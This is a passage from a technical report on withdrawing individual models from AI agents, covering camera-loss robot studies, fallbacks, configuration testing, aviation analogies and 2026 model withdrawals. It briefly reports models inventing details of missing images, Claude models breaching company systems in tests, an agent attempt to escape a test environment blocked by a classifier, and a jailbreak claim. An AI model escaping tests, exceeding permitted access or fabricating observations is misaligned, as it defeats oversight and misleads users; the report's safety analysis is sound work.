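| Wrist camera | 16.3% | 42.3% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Both wider-view cameras | 16.5% | 62.2% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| All cameras | 0% | 5.3% | 0% | 2.5% |

Losing one wrist camera did at least as much damage as losing both of the others, so the number of removed components doesn't predict the harm well. Special training helped GR00T in every row but did not help π0.5 when it lost its wrist camera. Without any cameras, pick-and-place was practically impossible. Some tasks with small appliances were less affected, and GR00T with MINT still completed 30.7% of them after losing all cameras at the same point.

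With all its cameras, GR00T solved 54.4% of scenes after MINT training, compared with 45.0% before. Most of the gain probably came from the extra training alone, because a version trained for the same extra amount without missing cameras solved 53.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with missing cameras may also improve normal performance, but the difference between the two versions was only 1.2 percentage points.

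MINT's predictor uses the last real images to generate what a missing camera would probably show, and it stops if checks find the prediction unreliable. This is sensible when a camera breaks. But if someone has objected to the camera, the predictor is another way to get the withdrawn capability, and it relies on images taken before the objection, so the operator would have to remove it too.

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug. The robot's model produces movements in short batches. When the team hid all camera input from a random 10% of the batches, the ordinary model's successes fell from 14 out of 30 to 2. A model trained for such losses succeeded 15 times out of 30 with or without them.

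Their training method estimates how much the model depends on language, vision and motor signals. It measures this from the weights that the model's attention blocks give to each input. If p_m is the share of attention that goes to input m, the three shares add up to 1. During training, the method repeatedly hides the input with the largest share. It also rewards the model for balancing the shares:

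loss = task loss − λH(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_m log p_m

H(p) is largest when the three shares are equal, and λ, which the team set to 0.001, determines how much the balance counts.

The choice of which inputs to hide seemed to matter. When the team hid inputs at random and left out the reward for balance, the robot succeeded only 4 times out of 30 with every camera working. Jiang and colleagues also chose the missing cameras at random but saw no such harm, so the problem may be specific to this robot. Even with the better method and working cameras, the robot failed all five attempts to close a zipper, whereas the ordinary model had succeeded in three. Five attempts per task are too few to measure such differences precisely.

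How a camera fails also affects the robot's behaviour. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared replacing a camera's images with black frames and repeating its last image. The table covers π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start, with 150 simulated episodes per condition.

| Outcome | Black frames | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
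| Pressed hard on something for several steps | 0% | 36.0% |

A frozen image was more dangerous than black frames because the robot had no sign that anything was wrong. For the first 20 steps, it moved in almost the same direction as it would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions had almost nothing in common. Black frames changed the robot's movements at once, but when the wrist camera went black after the robot had gripped an object, the robot dropped it more often than with a frozen image (4.0% of episodes against 2.0% for π0.5).

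Suh and colleagues repeated part of the test on a real robot that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten attempts with working cameras, nine with a black view of the scene and five with a frozen one. In two of the nine successes with the black view, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which the success rate doesn't show.

A software agent can have the same fault as a frozen camera. If the visitor desk's gateway refuses a call to the vision model but the desk reuses the last stored description, the planner may tell a new visitor about the previous visitor's parcel. To prevent this, the desk must also withhold stored descriptions from the planner.

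### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A language model may also invent the missing input. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without any images to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model confidently described details of the non-existent image more than 60% of the time. With additional instructions of a kind common in model evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

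The inventions were specific, including car number plates, expiry dates and medical diagnoses. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing scan or skin photograph 200 times, and it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. The team also found that the newest version of a model sometimes invented more than an older one, though newer models may do better.

Without any images, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of image understanding. The wording of a question often reveals the answer, and the question may have been in a model's training data. A correct answer after a revocation is therefore weak evidence that the agent can still process images, unless the answer depends on a detail in the picture that nobody could guess.

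Training offers a likely explanation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the training data never include questions with a missing image, so a model never learns how to handle them. It answers as if it had an image typical for the question. Training also penalizes a model little for ignoring the image if the question alone usually predicts the answer. In the ten subject areas the paper covers, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. The benefit of having the image varied from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so an operator can't assume that a model's test result in one subject applies to another.

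Telling the model that an image is missing changes its behaviour. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it there was no image and instructed it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. They interpret this as the model answering more cautiously and no longer relying on an imagined picture. They didn't measure how often the model invented details, so the result doesn't prove that a warning prevents invention.

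A builder can also detect the problem from outside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its answer when the image is removed. If the answers are nearly the same, the model was probably not using the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a similar check, in a system of several models that interpret heart images, reduced invented descriptions to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy.

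These studies tested missing images rather than revoked models, but the visitor desk could fail in the same way. Suppose the vision model has been revoked, a visitor asks whether a parcel looks damaged, and the vision tool returns an empty result. The planner might reply that one corner has a dent. This invented answer is worse for the visitor than losing the capability, because it sounds the same as one from a working vision model.

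### Choosing a fallback

The builder has to decide what the agent does when it needs a withdrawn component. The agent can refuse, ask a person, use a weaker model or stop safely, but the reason for the revocation rules out some of these options.

Refusing is acceptable whatever the reason. The visitor desk tells the visitor that it can't see the parcel and asks what the label says. A planner may invent an answer, so it is safer for ordinary program code to detect that vision is off and send the refusal itself.

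Asking a person preserves more of the service. A receptionist could read the label and type in the name, which would suit both a visitor who objects to the camera and an operator whose model is faulty. But the receptionist may be away, so the builder also needs a time limit and a second fallback for when nobody replies. For the staff door, that fallback has to be keeping the door closed.

A weaker model is a suitable replacement if the original was faulty, too expensive or no longer under licence. Like any replacement, it doesn't help if the objection is to the camera. Users also need to know about the change, or they may trust the weaker model as much as the original. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's description of two kinds of safeguard in its model Fable 5. For some restricted subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, users could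 see that a safeguard had intervened. For requests about building frontier language models, the safeguard secretly made the model less effective, though Anthropic soon ended the secrecy.

The agent needs to stop safely when it is partway through an action that it can't finish without the withdrawn component. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an example from model testing. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

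How to stop an action safely depends on how far it has gone. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which an agent's interpretation stops being provisional and becomes a stored record, a plan or a request to act. If the operator withdraws the vision model before the desk has sent Dr Okafor a message about the parcel, the desk can drop the description. If the message has already gone out, the desk may have to send a correction. A robot holding an object has a similar problem, because letting go may be more dangerous than holding on. The builder therefore needs to define a safe stopping state for each action.

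### Losing the safety classifier

Withdrawing most models takes something away from the agent. Withdrawing the safety classifier takes away a check, and the agent can then do more than before. If C means that the classifier is running and blocks a harmful draft, a harmful reply reaches the visitor when:

harmful reply = P ∧ ¬C

The sign ¬ means "not". The earlier formulas contained only AND and OR, so removing a component could never make a new capability possible. In this formula, removing the classifier makes C false and lets the harmful reply through. A search for cut sets won't reveal this danger, because it covers only capabilities the agent would lose.

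Ordinary performance scores may not reveal it either. Sidik and Rokach measured the share of available tools that an agent used, and AgentWarden scored 0.227 with its safety router and 0.225 without it. Yet the router was the only part of AgentWarden that checked each call and stopped dangerous ones before they ran. In a set of 100 hostile tasks, the language model refused 54 by itself, and the router blocked another 38 that would otherwise have depended on some other defence.

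Models sometimes run without such checks on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the released models, which is standard in such tests. The incidents show that a test without these safeguards needs some other barrier that works, though they don't establish that the safeguards would have prevented the break-ins.

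A builder can make the loss of a classifier safe by requiring its approval. If A means that the classifier has approved the draft, the rule for every reply becomes:

reply = P ∧ A

If the classifier fails or the operator withdraws it, no approval arrives and the desk stays silent. This is the same principle as the staff door, and it has the same drawback, because one missing model stops the whole conversation. A good compromise for a reception desk is to let it give answers that staff have written and checked in advance, and to send everything else to a person.

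An operator may still have a good reason to withdraw a classifier, for example if it blocks harmless work, as AgentWarden's did. The operator should then connect the replacement before removing the old classifier, so that no reply goes out unchecked.

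## Deciding and testing which combinations may run

Withdrawing any model can create an agent that nobody has tested. A configuration is one combination of components switched on and off. Each switch doubles the number of configurations, so n independent switches give 2ⁿ. The visitor desk's planner always stays on, which leaves five switches and 2⁵ = 32 configurations. Ten switches would give 1,024. GRAM can supply many combinations from one training run, but someone still has to test them.

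The number of configurations grows faster if a switch has more than two positions. If the operator could also replace each of the five models with a weaker one, the desk would have 3⁵ = 243.

Each configuration also needs several runs of each task, because an agent may follow a different path each time. With 100 test tasks and five runs of each, 32 configurations need 16,000 runs and 1,024 need 512,000.

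### Testing every pair of switches

Pairwise testing uses a small number of configurations. For any two switches, the tests must include all four pairings: both on, both off, and each one on while the other is off. Six tests are enough for the visitor desk.

| Test | Vision model | Speech recogniser | Speech synthesiser | Embedding model | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
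| 2 | on | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | off | off |
| 5 | off | on | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | on | on | on |

Every switch is off in test 1. Each is on in three of the other five tests, and no two switches have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of switches is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each switch in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so six tests can cover up to ten switches.

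None of these six tests is the desk's normal configuration or the one with only vision off. The operator can fix this by reversing every entry in a column, which preserves the coverage. Reversing every column except vision turns test 1 into the configuration with only vision off.

### Faults that need three settings

Suppose the desk's screen stays dark until the vision model detects a visitor or someone touches the keyboard. The operator withdraws the vision model and the speech synthesiser but leaves the speech recogniser on. A visitor asks a question aloud, and the answer goes to the dark screen, where the visitor can't see it. Changing the status of any one of the three models would have prevented this. With vision on, the screen would have lit up. With the synthesiser on, the visitor would have heard the answer. With the recogniser off, the visitor would have had to type, which also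 lights the screen.

The fault occurs only when all three settings are present, and none of the six tests in the table includes all three. Five switches form ten groups of three, and each group has eight possible combinations of settings, which makes 80 combinations in total. The six tests cover 55 of them.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures NIST examined between 1999 and 2004, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. Because testing only pairs of factors would miss some failures, it recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six.

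Ten tests can cover every setting of any three of the desk's five switches. Five of the tests have exactly one switch off, and the other five have exactly one switch on. For any three switches, the first group includes all three on and each one off by itself, and the second includes all three off and each one on by itself. This plan suits selective revocation because it includes every case in which the operator withdraws just one model. The operator should add the normal configuration as an eleventh test, for comparison. With ten switches, the same plan would need 20 tests, plus the normal configuration.

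Testing every combination of settings for any four of the desk's five switches takes at least 16 tests, half of its 32 configurations. A company that wants that much assurance may as well test all 32.

NIST's findings come from ordinary software, where a test usually passes or fails. An agent can also get gradually worse, so the tester has to set a minimum score for each configuration. The score depends on the job, so an operator might approve a configuration for one business system and reject it for another, as the screenshot experiments by Mo and colleagues suggest.

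### A short list of approved configurations

An operator can instead test a few configurations thoroughly and refuse all the others. Each approved configuration has its own tests, limits and fallback. A list for the visitor desk might look like this.

| Configuration | Switched off | Tests | Limits | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Nothing | All ordinary tasks | The desk's normal rules | Receptionist |
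| No vision | Vision model, the planner's image input, outside text-reading service | Spoken and typed tasks; attempts to get a picture described | No parcel descriptions; staff door stays shut | Visitor or receptionist reads the label |
| Keyboard and screen | Both speech models | Typed tasks; screen lights up for every reply | Only when a receptionist is present | Receptionist |
| Prepared answers | All five switchable models and every other image route | Menu works; no other text reaches the visitor | Only answers that staff have written | Receptionist |

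The "no vision" configuration turns off more than the vision model, because the operator has to remove a complete cut set to stop the desk from reading images.

If a component fails or someone revokes it, the desk should move to an approved configuration that uses only the components still in service. Suppose the vision model is already off and the speech recogniser fails. "No vision" needs the speech recogniser, and "keyboard and screen" was tested with vision on, so the desk has to fall back to prepared answers. If this happens often, the company can test another configuration and add it to the list.

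If revoking a model would lead to an unapproved configuration, the software must still revoke the model and refuse to run that configuration. A gateway that rejected the revocation order instead would leave the unwanted model running. The list of approved configurations therefore needs a last entry that the desk can always use, even if it is only a screen telling visitors to ring a bell.

Approval should rest on runs of the reduced agent. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) propose a scale from 0 to 7 for rating one released version of an agent. An agent can't score above 2 unless runs demonstrate its safety behaviours. When they rated 30 public agents from code and documentation alone, 17 scored 1, one scored 2, and the evidence was insufficient to rate the other 12. They also note that a benchmark score describes how one configuration performed on one set of tasks. A good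 score for the full visitor desk is therefore weak evidence of how the desk performs without vision.

### Aircraft that fly with equipment switched off

Aviation regulators have long decided which equipment an aircraft can fly without. eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, a section of the US federal regulations, forbids take-off with faulty equipment unless an approved minimum equipment list exists for that aircraft. The aircraft must also carry a letter of authorization and a record of the fault, and the pilot must follow the limits in the list and the letter. The list can't permit flight without equipment essential for safety in all conditions. Some smaller aircraft may fly without a list if the faulty equipment isn't required for the flight, someone has removed or deactivated it and labelled the control, and a qualified pilot or mechanic finds no hazard.

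*Minimum Equipment Requirements for General Aviation Operations Under 14 CFR Part 91* (2023), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains the system. Each aircraft type usually has a master list, from which an operator makes its own. The operator's list may be stricter but never looser. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work.

The same arrangement would suit AI agents. The visitor desk's builder could publish a master list of tested configurations, and each company could remove those that don't suit its building. The conditions for running a configuration could also depend on how the agent is used. Just as an aircraft can fly without de-icing equipment if it avoids icing conditions, the desk can operate without its vision model if a receptionist is beside it.

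The FAA also warns that turning off a switch may leave a system powered, so a mechanic may have to pull the circuit breaker and secure it. Similarly, an operator who changes the desk's settings may also have to block the vision model at the gateway.

In its guidance, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires the applicant to assess each item together with the next worst failure. The applicant must also calculate the risk numerically if the flight would then be one failure away from a hazardous condition, or one or two away from a catastrophic one, and no operating limit reduces the danger. For a visitor desk with no speech recogniser, the next worst failure might be a broken keyboard, which would leave visitors unable to ask for help without the bell.

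In the European examples, the autopilot counts as inoperative if it is affected by a failure of the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. An out-of-date navigation database also counts as inoperative, although one entry allows flights with one for up to ten days with extra checks. An agent's list could treat an outdated staff directory the same way.

The comparison fails in several places. Aviation lists mostly approve individual items rather than combinations. CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, acknowledges that a master list can't include every combination of faults. The FAA asks operators to consider before a flight how several faults interact, and a pilot can refuse to take off. The visitor desk has no pilot, and its planner is a poor substitute because it may not detect what it has lost. An agent's list should therefore name complete configurations.

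Minimum equipment lists also apply only until take-off. If equipment fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual. An agent may lose a model halfway through a task, so its builder has to test the switch to the new configuration as well as the configuration itself.

The lists also assume that someone will repair the equipment soon. But a visitor's objection to the camera isn't a fault to repair, and the right response may be to leave the vision model off permanently. Some agents, unlike aircraft parts, have also looked for other ways to do a job when a part was missing.

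### Medical devices with several functions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem when it reviews one function of a product that has several. For example, a manufacturer may want approval for software that analyses patient data in a product that also displays trends, which the FDA doesn't intend to review. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) recommends separating the reviewed function from the others as far as possible, because greater separation makes the function easier to review independently.

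Under the guidance, manufacturers check whether another function supplies data to the reviewed one, shares its code or memory, slows it down, or uses the same screen. If another function improves the reviewed one, the manufacturer should confirm that the other function's failure would do no harm. If the other function changes, the manufacturer has to reassess its effect.

An operator could ask the same questions before withdrawing a model. The visitor desk's speech recogniser doesn't use the vision model's data or code, so transcription should still work after vision is withdrawn. But the dark screen shows why the question about shared equipment matters. Gemma 4 12B would be a poor candidate for selective withdrawal because it processes images, sound and text with the same weights.

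The FDA guidance covers how other functions affect the one under review, which supports testing for dependencies. It is less useful as a model for revocation because it doesn't set out how to switch functions off while people are using the product. It also isn't a precedent for approving a list of reduced configurations.

### Keeping an inventory of models

Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and a vendor reports a flaw in one version of its vision model. The company needs an inventory that shows which agents use that version and what each agent could still do without it.

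The inventory should record every model's exact version, where it runs, who can switch it off and which approved configurations include it. For a local model, the company can record a hash of the weights. A hosted model is harder to track because a provider can change it without notice, as Naik and colleagues point out. The company can record the date of its last test and repeat a few tests regularly, though these may miss a small change.

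A machine-readable description of the agent could supply part of the inventory. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format from Oracle that lists an agent's models, tools and workflows. A builder can define a model once and refer to it by an identifier wherever the agent uses it. Searching the file for that identifier would find every declared use of the model. Software can also check that the description is valid before a run, for example that every agent has a language model.

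Amini and colleagues designed the format to move agents between software frameworks. A file can be valid even if no one has approved the configuration. The file may also list an outside service without identifying the models inside it, so the company would have to ask the supplier which models the service uses.

### Rehearsing a revocation

A company that first uses a switch in an emergency may discover that it doesn't work. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work and that organisations need to plan for it.

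*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, lists questions that people should answer before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident started, which effective action is least disruptive, who controls the switch, how to reach that person and how to verify the result. The questions were written for policymakers, but a company can use them for a rehearsal.

At the visitor desk, the operator could start a rehearsal while the vision model is describing a test parcel. The team would record how long the order took to reach every gateway and whether any later call got through. They would also check that the fallback worked and speech stayed on. One rehearsal should take place when the usual administrator is away, to check that someone else knows how to use the manual switch.

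Each of the desk's five switches can go from on to off while the other four are in any of 16 combinations, which makes 80 possible single withdrawals. A short list of approved configurations reduces this number too, because the team only has to rehearse withdrawals that start from one of them.

### Telling users and restoring a model

When aircraft equipment is out of service, the FAA requires a placard, normally next to its control, so that pilots know. The visitor desk needs an equivalent notice beside the camera, such as "This desk can't see parcels today. Please read out the label." The operator should take the wording from the approved configuration so that the planner can't invent it. The notice also has to be accurate about data collection, so it can't read "camera off" if the vision model is off but the camera is still recording.

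Switching the model back on should need a separate decision. The conditions depend on why the operator withdrew it:

- After a fault, the repaired version has to pass the tests for the configuration it will join.
- After a licence expires, the licensor has to grant a new one.
- After a visitor's objection, the operator needs valid consent, and the next visitor's consent doesn't permit the use of earlier pictures.
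- After a government order, the operator has to meet the authority's conditions.

The old test results may no longer apply if other components changed while the model was off. The agent's data may have changed too. If the embedding model was off for a week, records added that week have no vectors, and searches will miss them until someone creates the vectors. A different embedding model will usually have to process all the stored records, because its vectors aren't comparable with the old ones.

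Approval for a reduced configuration should have an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent by neglect. When the date passes, the desk should move to a more limited approved configuration or stop. It must not switch the withdrawn model back on, because the expiry of a test approval doesn't cancel a revocation. A restart shouldn't restore the model either. If the model is later restored, the operator should record who approved the restoration and which version returned to service, then repeat the tests on the live desk before removing the notice.

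## Single models and functions withdrawn in practice and in law

In two cases in 2026, individual models were withdrawn from agents that people were using at work. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers at once. That year, administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could also turn off Anthropic's models without turning off the assistant. The US order applied to named models, while the European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models, whole systems and particular uses.

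### An export order against two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

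The order restricted access by nationality, but the only control Anthropic could use in time was to shut off whole models, so American customers lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar order and keep serving everyone else. But it would have to collect a sensitive fact about each user. And because an agent that works unattended has no nationality, the developer would have to decide whether to check the person who started the task or everyone who receives the result.

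The letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, however, and the government may have had evidence that the company hadn't seen.

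All of Anthropic's other models kept running. On 12 June, three days after announcing Fable 5, GitHub suspended the model throughout its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, including the command-line version and the cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available there.

In a coding agent like this, the withdrawn model is the planner, so the agent needs a replacement before it can do anything. A person using GitHub's assistant could pick another model from a menu. Unless its builder had set a fallback, an unattended agent with Fable 5 written into its settings would get an error at every call until someone changed the settings.

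The replacement was probably less efficient. In GitHub's internal tests, Fable 5 did equivalent coding work with fewer tool calls and less text than earlier Opus models. An agent that moved back to Opus 4.8 would therefore probably take more steps, and its owner would pay for them.

Few companies had had time to depend on the model, however. GitHub was still rolling it out and had left it off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers. Microsoft was just as cautious with Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across its office programs. Microsoft's notice, included in itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, describes Fable 5 as an optional preview for evaluation, not production. Withdrawing a model that thousands of agents had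 used for a year would be a much harder test.

A withdrawal may also overload the fallback if many users move to it at once. IsDown, a website that tracks service failures, lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 about an hour after Anthropic's notice of the suspension. Displaced users may have caused these errors, but the log doesn't include a cause, and it also lists errors on the same model four days earlier.

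The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services while the company was still working to restore it on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations. An agent's recovery therefore depended on which supplier it used to reach the model, which is a good reason to record that supplier in the inventory.

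RANE (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came back, it would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. An agent that requested Fable 5 could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8. A company that had approved an agent with Fable 5 in early June had reason to test it again in July, even though the model name in its settings had not changed.

### The legal basis in the United States

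The US government used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive goods and technology, rather than an AI licensing law. Section 3(c) of an executive order from the same month states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. But the same section provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a later licensing law could use.

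*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the resulting framework for the most capable models is voluntary only in name. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objects to how this one acted. It wants a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

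Without published criteria, a company that runs agents can't predict which model the government might restrict next, and the June order left no time to prepare. However, nobody had to find the agents that used the restricted models, because the order applied to named models and their developer controlled access to them.

### Turning off Anthropic in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Customers can withdraw Anthropic's models from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that processes customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. A global administrator, who has the most control over a company's Microsoft account, can turn that subprocessor off. From January 2026, Microsoft turned it on by default for most commercial customers, but left it off by default in the EU, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland.

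The main reason to turn off Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot was where the data went. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026) notes that requests to these models left Microsoft's cloud for data centres mostly in the United States. Berry advised companies with unanswered questions to turn the models off until they had answers.

At first, administrators could only turn a provider on or off for everyone. According to a notice from Microsoft, they could allow a provider for chosen users or groups from late April 2026. A bank could then keep Claude for its marketing staff, for example, and withdraw it from everyone who handles client files. Anthropic had no comparable way to sort its users by nationality when the export order arrived.

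The effect of turning Anthropic off varies by feature. The table combines Microsoft's documentation with Berry's overview from June 2026.

| Feature | Role of Claude | With Anthropic off |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Optional | An OpenAI model answers |
| Researcher, which writes reports | Optional, alone or alongside an OpenAI model | OpenAI models remain |
| Copilot's editing in Excel and PowerPoint | Optional | The default OpenAI model remains |
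| Custom agents from Copilot Studio | The builder's choice | The agent moves to another suitable model, or fails if there is none |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint Agents, which create files | The only models | The agents disappear from the menus |
| Copilot Cowork, at its general release in June 2026 | The only models | The agent doesn't work |
| AI in SharePoint, in early 2026 | The only models | Users get an error |
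| Copilot in SharePoint, its successor | None | No effect |

### Features that continue with another model

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, can automatically replace an outside model that an administrator withdraws. When Anthropic's models first became available there in 2025, Microsoft named OpenAI's GPT-4o as the replacement. According to Microsoft's later documentation, the agent switches to a suitable internal model. If there is none, the agent stops with an error until its builder chooses a new model.

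The fallback keeps an agent in service, but its builder may never have tested it with the replacement model. An agent whose instructions work well with Claude may choose different tools or skip a step under another model. The builder can find out about the change. Asböck's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot* shows that Copilot Studio and the settings page for administrators both mark the models as unavailable. Someone who only talks to the agent may notice nothing except different answers. Microsoft advises builders not to use these outside models in production, which reduces the harm if they follow the advice.

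Microsoft says its Researcher agent may use one model to write a report and then another to improve its completeness and structure. Microsoft also offers an option that produces several reports on the same question. According to Berry, the agent's default mode combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Without Anthropic's Claude, a company can still get a report, but it loses the second opinion from a different developer's model. A simple test of whether Researcher still works would not detect this loss, because the agent would still produce a report.

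### Features that stop

The Word, Excel and PowerPoint Agents create documents from a conversation and use only Anthropic's models. When an administrator turns those models off, Microsoft removes the agents from the menus so that users don't start a task that can't finish. Copilot's editing inside Excel and PowerPoint is a separate feature and can continue with an OpenAI model. Because the names are similar, an administrator who knew only that "Copilot in Excel" would keep working might not expect to lose the Excel Agent.

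The same situation went badly in SharePoint, where companies store and share documents. Asböck reports in *AI in SharePoint (formerly SharePoint Knowledge Agent) no longer responds* that after Microsoft rebuilt SharePoint's AI assistant on Claude, the assistant might try to connect endlessly, give no response or show an error in companies where Anthropic was off. The official message attributed the problem to the organisation's "AI provider settings", which ordinary users could neither see nor change. Microsoft advised administrators to leave the preview altogether if they didn't want Anthropic.

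Those companies' administrators had kept Anthropic turned off, so the companies lost the feature when Microsoft made it depend on Anthropic. An operator can therefore lose a capability through a supplier's update without changing any settings.

Microsoft later removed the dependency, so a customer who turns Anthropic off no longer loses the feature. In a notice copied on PUPUWEB, Microsoft promised that other models would become available. Its *Get started with Copilot in SharePoint (preview)* now lists an OpenAI model, which Microsoft chooses and may change.

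Copilot Cowork still had the problem at its general release on 16 June 2026, four days after the export order. It ran on Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only to customers in its preview programme (Microsoft, 2026). The order didn't cover Opus or Sonnet, so Cowork could launch without Fable 5, but a customer that turned off all Anthropic models would have lost Cowork.

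*Data Risks* (Berry, 2026), a January brief, found that a customer who turned Anthropic off lost only the three agents that create Office files. By Berry's June overview, SharePoint's assistant and Cowork also depended on Anthropic, but SharePoint's dependency ended soon afterwards. Because dependencies can change within months, an operator that relies on a supplier's agents has to check the supplier's current documentation before each withdrawal, and then try the features it needs.

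### A switch for the provider or for the model

Microsoft's main switch controls who processes the data. It withdraws all of Anthropic's models together, so it is too broad for a customer that objects to just one. In Cowork, however, Microsoft gave Fable 5 its own setting because that model had different data terms.

The same kind of switch can also be too narrow. In July 2026, Microsoft added one for models that OpenAI runs itself. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* states that GPT-5.6 would also be available through Microsoft's own cloud. A customer that turned off OpenAI as a subprocessor could therefore still be using GPT-5.6, with Microsoft processing the data. That is fine if the customer is worried about where its data goes, but not if it has found a flaw in GPT-5.6 and wants to stop using the model.

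European customers have another switch that covers only Copilot's use of Anthropic models inside Office programs. Microsoft describes it as separate from the main switch and turns it on by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026. When the main switch is on, even for a few users, administrators can't change the narrower one. Claude may therefore be available in Excel and PowerPoint even when the main switch is off. However, Microsoft warns on the same page that Anthropic's models are unavailable unless the customer has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor, which is hard to reconcile with a separate switch. An administrator who needs to be certain should set both switches and then check in Excel.

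Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, announced on 5 November that Microsoft would process requests to Claude within the EU and EFTA by the end of the year. The models were then still off by default in those countries. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will turn them on there on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled the setting.

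Keeping the data in Europe removes one objection to Claude, but a company may have others, such as a contract that names its permitted suppliers. If its administrator left the switch alone because it was already off, Microsoft may have no recorded refusal to respect. Companies that want a model to stay off should make that choice explicitly, even if it is off by default.

### Three units in the EU's AI Act

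The AI Act contains powers and duties that could each remove a model from an agent, but they act on different things.

| Provision | Acts on | Who has to act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | A use: inferring emotions at work or in education | Whoever sells or uses a system for that purpose | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 93 | A general-purpose AI model | The model's provider, at the European Commission's request | 2 August 2026 |
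| Article 20 | A high-risk AI system | The system's provider | 2 December 2027 for most systems, after a postponement |

The last date was originally 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it, and chose 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Correcting a high-risk system

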